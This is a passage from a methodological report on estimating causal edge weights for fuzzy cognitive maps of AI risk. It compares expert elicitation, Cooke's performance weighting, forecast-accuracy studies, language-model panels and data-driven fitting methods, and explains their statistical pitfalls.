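Here ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. T multiplies each arrow's weight by −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities p, q and 1 − p − q, U contains random noise, M keeps the noise off the diagonal, and c and d scale the map and the noise. The noise averages out, so the mean of many simulated experts' maps approaches c(1 − 2p − q) times the original map. With c = 1, p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, this factor is 0.6, so an arrow with a true weight of 0.5 ends up at 0.30. Averaging recovers the relative strengths of the arrows because the simulated errors are independent by design. But every weight comes out too weak, however many experts are averaged, because they all lose or reverse arrows at the same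 rate.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Measuring disagreement within a panel can't reveal an error that all the experts share, so their answers also have to be checked against known facts. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, does this with seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. The experts answer them alongside the questions of interest, and the analyst uses their scores on the seed questions to weight their other answers.

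Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe two scores. Statistical accuracy, their term for calibration, is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the expert's if the expert's stated probabilities were right. An expert who gives a 5% value, a median and a 95% value divides the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually fall in each range and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares, the score for N questions is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

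2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

Informativeness measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a broad background distribution. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their statistical accuracy and informativeness scores, and the standard version gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff.

The table shows two invented experts who each answer ten seed questions.

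| Expert | True values in each range | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 |

B's ranges are roughly half as wide as A's, but six of the ten true values fall outside them. A therefore gets more than 99% of the weight, even without a cutoff. Experts can't gain much by giving falsely narrow ranges, because doing so lowers their statistical accuracy much faster than it raises their informativeness.

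### What cross-validation found

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) is the largest test and covers 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, so a conventional test would reject their stated probabilities.

Cooke and colleagues compared performance weights with equal weights by setting the performance weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and scoring both combinations on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies, and the typical ratio between the scores was 1.63. The advantage came from narrower distributions. Equal weights had better average statistical accuracy, at 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights may therefore give narrower estimates for a causal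 map, but these results don't show that the estimates would be better calibrated.

The advantage also depended on how accurate the best expert was. The ratio was 2.1 in studies where that expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and only 1.2 in the others. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split, and seven of them went from no weight to all of it depending on which questions the analysts left out.

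Earlier tests were less favourable. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but none in a larger one. These researchers left out one question at a time and tested the weights on it. Colson and Cooke object that this penalises performance weighting, because leaving out a question gives more weight to the experts who did badly on it. The objection is reasonable, but Cooke invented the performance-weighting method and co-wrote both favourable comparisons, so an independent replication would be valuable.

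Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If the differences were due to luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimated that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

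Across all the studies, averaging experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as performance weighting. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. Modellers who average single influence ratings to build an FCM are using a method most like averaging medians, the least accurate of the three. The difference in accuracy may be smaller for FCM weights, since the limits of −1 and 1 prevent a few huge answers from dominating the average.

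Good seed questions are hard to write in any field, and especially for AI risk. The studies that Colson and Cooke examined used 7 to 17 each. An analyst could ask how many incidents a database will record next quarter, but an expert could answer well by knowing the current level or trend without knowing how much deployment contributes to incidents. A seed question for an edge weight needs a measured effect that the experts haven't heard about, such as the result of an unpublished experiment. Few such experiments exist, most concern the arrows that are easiest to study, and their results can become outdated when new models appear.

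### From quantities to dependence

Most tests of the classical model concern single quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples. An edge weight is a judgement about how two quantities move together, or more strictly, how one changes when someone changes the other. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, point out that historical data on dependence are often missing or too costly to obtain. Modellers therefore ask experts, but without the data they can seldom check the answers.

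Experts can state a correlation directly or give a conditional exceedance probability: if Y turns out above its median, how likely is X to be above its own? An answer of 50% means no dependence. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the right answer is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 70%.

Werner, Hanea and Morales describe a comparison of direct estimates and exceedance probabilities, using measurements of fine particles near five power stations in Alabama. Direct estimates were closer to the measured values on average, but exceedance probabilities did better on a calibration score designed for dependence, so which method looked more accurate depended on the score. In *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*, Morales Nápoles argues that the usual scores for judgements of uncertainty are not sufficient for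 judgements of dependence. One difficulty is that a single observation can test a range for one quantity, whereas measuring a correlation takes many paired observations.

Averaging also makes judged correlations more accurate. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that accuracy improves with more experts and with more ways of asking, though with diminishing gains, and that adding experts generally helps much more than adding ways of asking. The diminishing gains fit the algebra above, in which averaging shrinks only the independent part of the error.

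A correlation may be the wrong edge weight even if an expert judges it perfectly, because two concepts can rise together without either affecting the other, as spending and restrictions do in the five-concept map. To test a judgement of causal strength, someone has to change the cause and measure the result.

### Forecasts of AI's effects

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has run the clearest test of this kind for AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers predicted that the tools would cut their time by 24%. Among outside experts, economists predicted an average cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer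 with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

This study tested experts' judgements of an effect, and every group got the sign wrong. Because the groups shared this error, averaging their forecasts would still have predicted a large speed-up. The result weakens the case for trusting experts even on the sign of an effect, though it comes from 16 developers doing one kind of work.

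METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. If the effect reversed, a weight measured in early 2025 was out of date within about a year. The original forecasts were still wrong about the tools developers had at the time.

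*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) measured uplift, the change in a person's chance of success caused by access to AI. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Together, the tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the other group. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. A later analysis that pooled the individual tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

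The trial tests an effect, so forecasts of its outcome would make good seed questions for an arrow from AI access to laboratory success. They would be less useful for an arrow from AI access to attacks, because an attacker also needs motives, materials and a way to avoid detection.

### Forecasts of trends and probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has mostly tested judgements about trends. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts on the subject gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, but we can't tell from this whether they misjudged the effect of computing power, research effort or something else. A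 person can also predict a trend well by extrapolating from past data, without understanding its causes.

The institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) includes forecasts of both a trend and a conditional probability. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected that to happen after 2030, but further testing suggested that a model had already done it by spring 2025, so their forecast of the trend was wrong. Their estimate of a fivefold increase in risk is the part that resembles an edge weight. It remains untested, because even at 1.5% a year such an epidemic would be expected less than once in 60 years.

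A larger panel judged the effect of policy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks over five years, first assuming business as usual and then assuming "pragmatic" mitigations by governments and organisations. They defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The gap between the two scenarios is a judged effect of mitigation:

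| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Copying these differences directly into a map would be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also can't tell whether the larger reductions reflect risks that are easier to treat or just higher starting points. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities under business as usual, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the panel's average might vary with a different sample of experts. Like the interval in the hundred-expert example, it leaves out any error the experts share. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

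Other forecasters have given much lower probabilities for more strictly defined outcomes. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of those tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths, so the gap is partly due to differences in what forecasters were asked. It is too early to tell from outcomes which group is better calibrated.

### Can language models stand in for experts?

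Modellers can now generate whole expert panels with little effort. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used a single language model to play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three possible states each, then scored how strongly each state supports or hinders each state of every other factor. That takes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, more than most human panels would tolerate. Each score runs from −3 to 3 and has a confidence code from 1 to 5, which the paper converts into a standard deviation, from 1.5 at the lowest confidence to 0.2 at the highest.

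Readers can inspect the reasoning because Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts. But five characters played by one model share its training and therefore many of its errors, even if they are instructed to disagree. The standard deviations are calibrated only if the model's confidence matches its errors, which an argument between the characters can't establish.

Using many different models may not add much independence either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a survey question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers. He compared their answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers:

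| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models' typical answer lies between the researchers' median and mean, so how well they agree with the researchers depends on which of the two is used for comparison. The models' answers vary much less than the researchers', and a modeller who used their spread as the uncertainty of a weight would get a range about a fifth as wide. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo training data, including published surveys. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

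The choice of model matters too. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Newer models agreed with each other more closely, but didn't give higher estimates. Repeating the question also changed the answers. Stable differences between models and settings accounted for only 54% of the variation in single answers, but 85% of the variation in five-run averages. Kauk used only one English prompt, so his results don't show how much the wording matters. Wording could matter a great deal for edge weights, since "how strongly does deployment affect incidents?" leaves more room for interpretation than a question about extinction.

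SaferAI has compared language models' estimates with those of human experts, but even close agreement would not show that the models are accurate. A model that perfectly imitated the forecasters in METR's first trial would have predicted a large speed-up, when the developers actually slowed down. Language models, like people, need to be tested on measured effects, and for models these must be effects that they can't have seen in training. For the extinction question, Kauk similarly suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes.

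## How are edge weights estimated from historical data?

An analyst who has past measurements of the concepts can estimate edge weights without asking anyone how strong each influence is. For a fuzzy cognitive map (FCM), the simplest way is to rearrange the update rule so that ordinary regression applies. Other methods adjust or search for weights until the map behaves as the analyst wants. A weight that fits past data closely may still not measure causal strength, because that depends on how the data arose.

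### The update rule as a regression

With the logistic f and c = 1, a concept's new value is xⱼ(t+1) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the sum of the incoming influences. Solving for z gives

ln( xⱼ(t+1) / (1 − xⱼ(t+1)) ) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ(t)

The left side is the log-odds of the new value. The right side is linear in the weights, so each concept gets its own regression on its parents' values one step earlier. For deployment in the five-concept map, the equation is

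ln( D(t+1) / (1 − D(t+1)) ) = w_CD · C(t) + w_RD · R(t) + e(t)

where e(t) stands for measurement error and influences outside the map. The true weights are 0.6 and −0.5.

When that map started with every concept at 0.5, deployment moved to 0.512 and then to 0.519. Those two steps give two equations:

0.5 w_CD + 0.5 w_RD = 0.050
0.587 w_CD + 0.550 w_RD = 0.077

Without rounding, the solution is exactly 0.6 and −0.5. With concept values recorded to only two decimals, the same two steps would give 0.90 and −0.82. Capability and restrictions rise almost together, so small errors in their values can greatly change how the estimated effect is divided between them.

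Feng, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Learning of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps With Noisy Data*, use this rearrangement to fit maps with hundreds of concepts. They solve a separate least-squares problem for each concept and keep every weight between −1 and 1.

The method needs values strictly between 0 and 1, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. Errors also have a larger effect near 0 and 1. An error of 0.01 changes the log-odds by 0.04 when the true value is 0.5, but by about 0.7 when it turns 0.98 into 0.99. A modeller who sets the top of the deployment scale just above the highest value on record therefore gives the most recent years a disproportionate influence on the fitted weights.

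The data also can't separate the weights from the steepness of f. If f has steepness c, the log-odds equal c times the weighted sum, so a weight of 0.6 with c = 1 fits exactly as well as a weight of 0.12 with c = 5.

Most regressions include a constant, but the basic FCM rule has none, so a concept with no incoming influence always takes the value 0.5. If the true value for incidents without any deployment is 0.1, the regression distorts the weight on D→I to compensate. *A Review on Methods and Software for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Felix, Nápoles and colleagues, 2017) describes a logistic function with an adjustable offset h. With c = 1, this adds a constant of −h to the regression and removes the problem.

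### Least squares, the pseudoinverse and penalties

Least squares finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors e(t). The matrix X holds the parents' values, with a row for each time step and a column for each parent, and the vector y holds the log-odds. The fitted weights are w = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. If no parent's column is a linear combination of the others, X⁺ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ and the solution is unique.

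If the data are too few or too repetitive, many sets of weights fit equally well, and the pseudoinverse returns the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The first step of the example alone shows only that the two weights on deployment add up to 0.1. The pseudoinverse sets each to 0.05, which implies that restrictions increase deployment, and nothing in the calculation shows that this sign is wrong.

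Penalties make a preference among weights more explicit. Ridge regression minimises the squared errors plus λ Σ w², and lasso minimises the squared errors plus λ Σ |w|, where a larger λ pulls the weights more strongly towards zero. Suppose two parents vary equally and independently, and least squares gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.1. Ridge shrinks both in the same proportion, for example to 0.48 and 0.08. Lasso subtracts the same amount from both and stops at zero, which might give 0.48 and 0 and so remove the second parent's arrow from the map.

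Feng and colleagues add a lasso penalty because large maps usually have only a small fraction of the possible arrows. But a missing arrow in a lasso fit is weak evidence that there is no influence. When two parents move together, as capability and restrictions do in the example, lasso may keep one and drop the other even if both matter. Analysts usually choose the λ that gives the best predictions on held-out data, so they tune the penalty for forecasting rather than for finding causes. A penalty can also pull weights towards experts' values instead of towards zero.

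### Hebbian rules

Hebbian learning takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. Applied to an FCM, a Hebbian rule changes the weight between two concepts according to how they move together. Felix and colleagues give this formula for the earliest version, differential Hebbian learning:

new wᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + η(Δxᵢ Δxⱼ − wᵢⱼ)

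Here Δxᵢ and Δxⱼ are the latest changes in the two concepts, and η is a small learning rate. If the cause hasn't changed, the weight stays the same.

Suppose the weight on the arrow from capability to deployment starts at 0.6, η is 0.1, capability rises by 0.2 and deployment rises by 0.1. The new weight is 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.6), or 0.542. It falls even though the two concepts rose together, because the rule moves it towards the product of the two changes. Over many steps, the weight settles near the average of that product, which depends on how much the concepts fluctuate. In a period with fluctuations half as large, the same causal influence would produce a weight a quarter of the size.

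As Felix and colleagues point out, another weakness is that the rule accounts for only two concepts at a time. A later version, the balanced differential algorithm, also accounts for other concepts that change in the same step, but researchers have applied it only to on-off maps.

Most Hebbian methods start from experts' weights and adjust them. *Unsupervised learning techniques for fine-tuning fuzzy cognitive map causal links* (Papageorgiou, Stylios and Groumpos, 2006) applies two such methods to an industrial control problem. The aim is to make the map settle in a desired region, which makes sense for an engineer who wants a tank to stay at a safe level. In a map of AI risk, the same procedure would change the weights until incidents settled at the level the modeller wanted, so the weights would not measure how strongly deployment causes incidents.

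Papageorgiou and colleagues object that weights found purely by evolutionary search often have no accepted physical meaning. Felix and colleagues note that Hebbian methods may preserve the causal meaning of the experts' weights because these methods change the weights only slightly. In that case the meaning comes from the experts, and learning adds little evidence. A data-driven Hebbian method can start from random weights, but then there is no expert meaning to preserve.

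### Genetic search

*Learning and Aggregation of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Stach, 2010) estimates weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random weight matrices. The algorithm scores each matrix by using it to predict every observed state from the previous one and measuring the error. Matrices with smaller errors are more likely to be selected. The algorithm then swaps blocks of weights between selected matrices, changes some weights at random, and repeats the process for up to 30,000 generations.

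This search uses the same pairs of successive observations as the regression, so it gets no extra information from the data. It measures errors on the original 0-to-1 scale instead of in log-odds, so values near 0 or 1 don't dominate the fit, and it can handle an on-off f, which has no inverse. But it is slow, and a 40-concept map took Stach about three hours on a single processor.

*Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (Wozniak, Mkhitaryan and Giabbanelli, 2022) fits a separate map to each of 722 people in a Dutch study of fruit eating. Each map has 16 concepts, and each person answered the survey three times. Fitting a map therefore meant choosing 256 weights to match only 32 values from the second and third surveys. The paper reports that the maps can follow each person's answers closely. However, very different maps could have done so too.

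### Do learned maps recover the true weights?

Nobody knows the true weights of a real social system, so Stach tested genetic learning on simulated data. He generated random maps, ran them to produce series, and had the algorithm learn new maps from those series. He then compared the learned and true maps by running both from ten new starting states and by comparing their weights directly. He also tested a version in which he first gave the algorithm the share of possible arrows that the true map contained.

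The table gives average errors for maps in which 40% of the possible arrows exist. "Series" is the average error in concept values on the new runs, and "weights" is the average error per weight.

| Concepts | Plain search: series | Plain search: weights | Search told the share of arrows: series | Search told the share of arrows: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.361 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
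| 10 | 0.136 | 0.385 | 0.124 | 0.168 |
| 20 | 0.152 | 0.413 | 0.146 | 0.203 |
| 40 | 0.167 | 0.436 | 0.164 | 0.245 |

Both versions reproduced new series more accurately than the two Hebbian methods Stach tried, which had errors of about 0.2. A random map had an error of 0.37.

The results for the weights are much less impressive. If the true maps' non-zero weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1, which fits the scores Stach reports for random maps, an empty map with every weight at zero would have an average error of about 0.20. The plain search did worse than that at every size. The search that was given the share of arrows recovered the weights of five-concept maps almost perfectly, but at 20 concepts it was no closer to the true weights than an empty map. It still found some structure at 10 concepts, where it correctly identified 69% of the arrows that existed and 85% of the gaps.

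The five-concept maps from the plain search predicted new series with an error of only 0.012, even though their weights were off by 0.36 on average. A likely reason is that many simulated runs soon reach a resting state, so a map with the right resting state scores well even if its individual weights are wrong.

Stach found the same pattern with a published map of slurry, a mixture of solid particles and liquid. The map has 13 concepts, such as temperature and viscosity, and 39% of the possible arrows, but the plain search filled in 95%. When Stach varied the share of arrows he gave the algorithm from 10% to 100%, the error on new series ranged only from 0.132 to 0.151, while the error in the weights ranged from 0.117 to 0.392. He concluded that many structurally different maps behave alike. The weights in the slurry map are mostly small, so an empty map would have had a weight error of about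 0.08, lower than any of the learned maps.

These tests favoured the algorithm. The simulated series came from an FCM, included every concept, and had no measurement error, and Stach gave the algorithm the correct form and steepness of f. None of this holds for data on AI deployment and regulation, so the algorithm would probably recover the weights less accurately.

### A comparison with regression that wasn't run

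*Fuzzy Cognitive Map vs Regression* (Rotshtein and Katielnikov, 2021) presents an FCM as an alternative to regression but doesn't fit a regression for comparison. Its map describes how nine factors, such as the driver's skill, road conditions and the quality of maintenance, affect a car's reliability. An expert supplied the 20 weights. The "observations" were also expert judgements. They consist of 15 combinations of factor levels, each with the reliability the expert thought would result.

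A genetic algorithm then adjusted the weights, keeping their signs fixed and changing each by at most about 0.2. The average error in reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.051 to 0.035. Rotshtein and Katielnikov measured both errors on the 15 cases they used for tuning, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. About half of the weights ended at or very near the edge of their allowed range, so the final weights depended heavily on the limits.

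Their version of the map also drops the logistic function and passes on changes in each concept instead, so its predictions are a linear function of the nine factors. An ordinary regression on those factors could reproduce all of them, and least squares would fit the 15 cases at least as well by squared error. Unlike a regression, the map shows the paths by which one factor acts through another. But this exercise tested how well a map can match an expert's own opinions, and it gives no reason to expect an FCM to forecast better than regression.

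### Counting cases in a Bayesian network

A modeller can fit a Bayesian network by counting cases. Suppose 25 countries in the records have high AI capability and tight restrictions, and 10 of them have high deployment. The estimated probability of high deployment for that combination is 10/25, or 40%. The modeller repeats the count for every other combination of capability and restrictions. If the network has a separate copy of each concept for each year, the modeller takes capability and restrictions from one year and deployment from the next.

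Counting gives no estimate for a combination of parent values that never occurred, and it gives a probability of 0% or 100% for a combination with a single case. A common remedy is to add one imaginary case of each outcome to every combination. If the single real case had high deployment, the estimated probability of high deployment is then 2/3 instead of 100%. Unlike the regression, counting doesn't assume that the parents' effects add up, but it has to estimate many more numbers from the same data.

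### When a fitted weight measures causal strength

Felix and colleagues warn that methods that minimise prediction errors can't guarantee that the relations they find are causal. Regressions and counts can't guarantee this either. A fitted weight measures the effect of changing the parent only if nothing outside the equation both affects the outcome and varies systematically with the parent.

**Common causes** break this condition. For example, a research breakthrough can raise capability directly and also attract spending. Suppose that the true weight of the arrow from spending to capability is 0.7, that a one-unit rise in breakthroughs adds 0.5 to the log-odds of capability, and that breakthroughs tend to be 0.4 units higher for each extra unit of spending. The fitted weight is then 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9. Adding a good measure of breakthroughs to the regression solves the problem. More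 years of data on spending and capability alone would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

A common cause can also produce an apparent causal link where none exists. Spending and restrictions both follow from deployment in the five-concept map, so an analyst who regressed spending on restrictions alone could find that restrictions encourage spending.

**Feedback within one time step** matters when the data are coarse. The FCM rule has restrictions this year affecting deployment next year, but companies and governments can both react within months. Let d and r be the amounts by which deployment and restrictions differ from their usual levels in the same year, and suppose that

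d = −0.5r + u
r = 0.4d + v

where u and v are independent outside shocks, such as a new product or an election. Regressing d on r should ideally return −0.5. With a large sample it returns

(0.4 Var(u) − 0.5 Var(v)) / (0.16 Var(u) + Var(v))

If the shocks have equal variance, the regression estimate is −0.09. If the shocks to deployment have twice the standard deviation of the shocks to restrictions, it is +0.67, so restrictions seem to increase deployment. In that case, the estimate mostly reflects governments responding to growth. Monthly data can help by separating the action from the reaction, unless companies react to rules before they take effect. Another remedy is to use only changes in restrictions whose causes are unrelated to deployment, such as a court striking down a rule on procedural grounds. Economists call the source of such a change an instrument.

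**Wrong lags** can hide an influence. Suppose that incidents lead to new restrictions with a weight of 0.4, but only after three years. An analyst who fits the basic update rule to quarterly data looks for an effect after one quarter. If 90% of any deviation from the usual level of incidents carries over to the next quarter, the fitted weight is about 0.13, and if none carries over, it is zero. Trying several lags helps, though with little data one of them may fit well by chance. Uneven spacing between measurements is another problem. Wozniak and colleagues surveyed people at the start, after one month and after four months, and matched these surveys to successive steps of the map, so a single weight had to describe one month of influence in the first step and three months in the second.

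**Omitted concepts** can also change what a weight means without making it wrong. Suppose deployment raises incidents with a weight of 0.5 but also leads companies to adopt more safety measures. If each unit of deployment brings 0.4 units of safety measures, and each of those lowers the log-odds of incidents by 0.6, a regression without safety measures gives 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26. This is the correct total effect of deployment as long as companies keep responding in the same way, but it is too low for a policy that speeds up deployment and leaves safety budgets fixed. A modeller who later added safety measures to the map with their own arrows but kept the 0.26 would count their effect twice. Leaving out a concept that affects incidents but has no connection with deployment is less of a concern, because it adds noise without shifting the weight.

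### Good forecasts and wrong interventions

Forecasts can still be accurate despite all of these problems. In the example with feedback, when the shocks to deployment are large, deployment is high in years with unusually tight restrictions, so a forecaster who learns that restrictions are tight should expect high deployment. But if a government tightened restrictions because the same +0.67 led it to expect more deployment, it would reduce deployment.

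A map can forecast well without containing any causal claim. Stach built one to predict enrolment at the University of Alabama between 1972 and 1992. Its error was 2.1%, compared with 2.6% for the best of the other fuzzy-set methods in his comparison that used a single model for the whole period. Its nine concepts were all combinations of the level of enrolment and its latest change, such as "high and falling", so its weights could not be used to predict what would happen if the university raised its fees.

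In the five-concept map, two sets of weights can fit the same observations but predict different effects of an intervention. If the weight from capability to deployment is 0.136 instead of 0.6, and restrictions have no effect on deployment, the map still settles at the same values for all five concepts, so both versions fit every observation of the system at rest. But clamping restrictions at 1 instead of 0 lowers deployment by about 0.12 in the original map and doesn't change it in the other.

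An analyst needs data from a period when restrictions changed for reasons unrelated to capability or deployment to tell these maps apart. The usual test of a forecasting model, which holds back the last few years of a series, can't distinguish them if no such change happened in those years. Randomised trials such as METR's study of AI coding tools create such changes on purpose, but nobody can randomise national AI laws in the same way. For an arrow such as R→D, the analyst has to look for them in the historical record, for example where a court suspended a rule or where a rule took effect in one country but not in a similar one.

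## What goes wrong when the history is short or missing?

An analyst with yearly data for 2019 to 2026 has eight values of each concept, and so seven transitions from one year to the next. In a map of 20 concepts with every possible arrow, each concept has 19 incoming weights, so the regression for each concept has seven equations and 19 unknowns. Unless some years duplicate others, infinitely many sets of weights fit those equations perfectly. Some weights would fit random numbers just as perfectly if they replaced the outcome, so a perfect fit is no evidence that any of the weights are right. Keeping every weight between −1 and 1 rules out some of the sets but generally leaves infinitely many.

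Deleting arrows helps if the analyst has grounds for deleting them. With three causes and a constant, seven transitions are enough to estimate all four values, with three left over for checking the fit. But if the analyst also lets the data pick the causes, there are 969 possible sets of three from the 19. Even if the outcome were pure noise, an average of about 18 of those sets would explain more than 95% of its variation. Someone therefore has to choose the causes before looking at the fit, which usually means asking experts.

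Monthly data would give more than 80 transitions, but a law that changes once in eight years provides only one change, no matter how often anyone records it. Pooling data from several companies or countries also adds observations, but requires assuming that the same weight applies in all of them.

### Causes that rise together

A concept with only two causes can still defeat the regression. Suppose capability depends on computing power and research spending, with true weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and both causes rise almost in step. If they vary equally and have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference between the fitted weights is

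√((1 + r)/(1 − r))

times the standard error of their sum. At r = 0.98 this factor is about 10.

If each cause has a standard deviation of 0.2 over the seven transitions, and the errors in the log-odds of capability have a standard deviation of 0.05, then the sum of the weights, 0.7, has a standard error of about 0.1, while each separate weight has a standard error of 0.47. Fitted weights of 0.9 for computing power and −0.2 for spending would not be unusual, and they would give good forecasts as long as the two causes kept rising together. But if export controls lowered computing power by 0.3 and left spending unchanged, the fitted weights would predict a fall of 0.27 in the log-odds of capability, instead of the 0.12 given by the true weights.

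At the same correlation, it would take about 160 years of data to reduce the standard error of each weight to 0.1. A single year in which a chip shortage left computing power 0.4 behind spending would reduce the standard error to about 0.14.

The recent history of AI is much like this example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could speed up AI research and collects estimates of how fast its ingredients have grown. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, staff at leading labs two- to threefold, and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the three grow along nearly parallel lines, so it is hard to tell from the record which of them drove progress.

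### Trends without a causal link

Two unrelated series will correlate strongly if both grow steadily. If one quantity grows by 30% a year and another by 60%, their correlation over eight years is 0.99, and the correlation of their logarithms is exactly 1. An analyst could get a similar result from AI benchmark scores and the number of AI laws in force, or from either one and sales of almost any new product.

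The usual remedy is to compare growth rates and check whether one quantity grew unusually fast in the same years as the other. This removes the shared trend, but also most of the apparent information. With seven growth rates, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 to pass the conventional 5% test, so the test would probably miss a real influence of moderate strength.

### Measures that run out or change

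Most benchmarks have a maximum score. Once AI systems get close to it, recorded capability stops rising while computing power keeps growing, so the fitted weight between them falls even if the effect of computing power on capability hasn't changed.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. It was meant to leave more room to measure improvement, but estimating it requires tasks that the system fails. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

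Adding harder tasks changes what the measure means. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. On the new set, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The ratio between them grew from 16 to 59, although neither model had changed. METR considers the new set an improvement and thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If an analyst combined old scores for early models with new scores for later ones, the edge weights would partly reflect the change in tasks.

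### Three growth rates from one table

The same release shows how much depends on where the data start. The last column converts METR's doubling times into growth over a year.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

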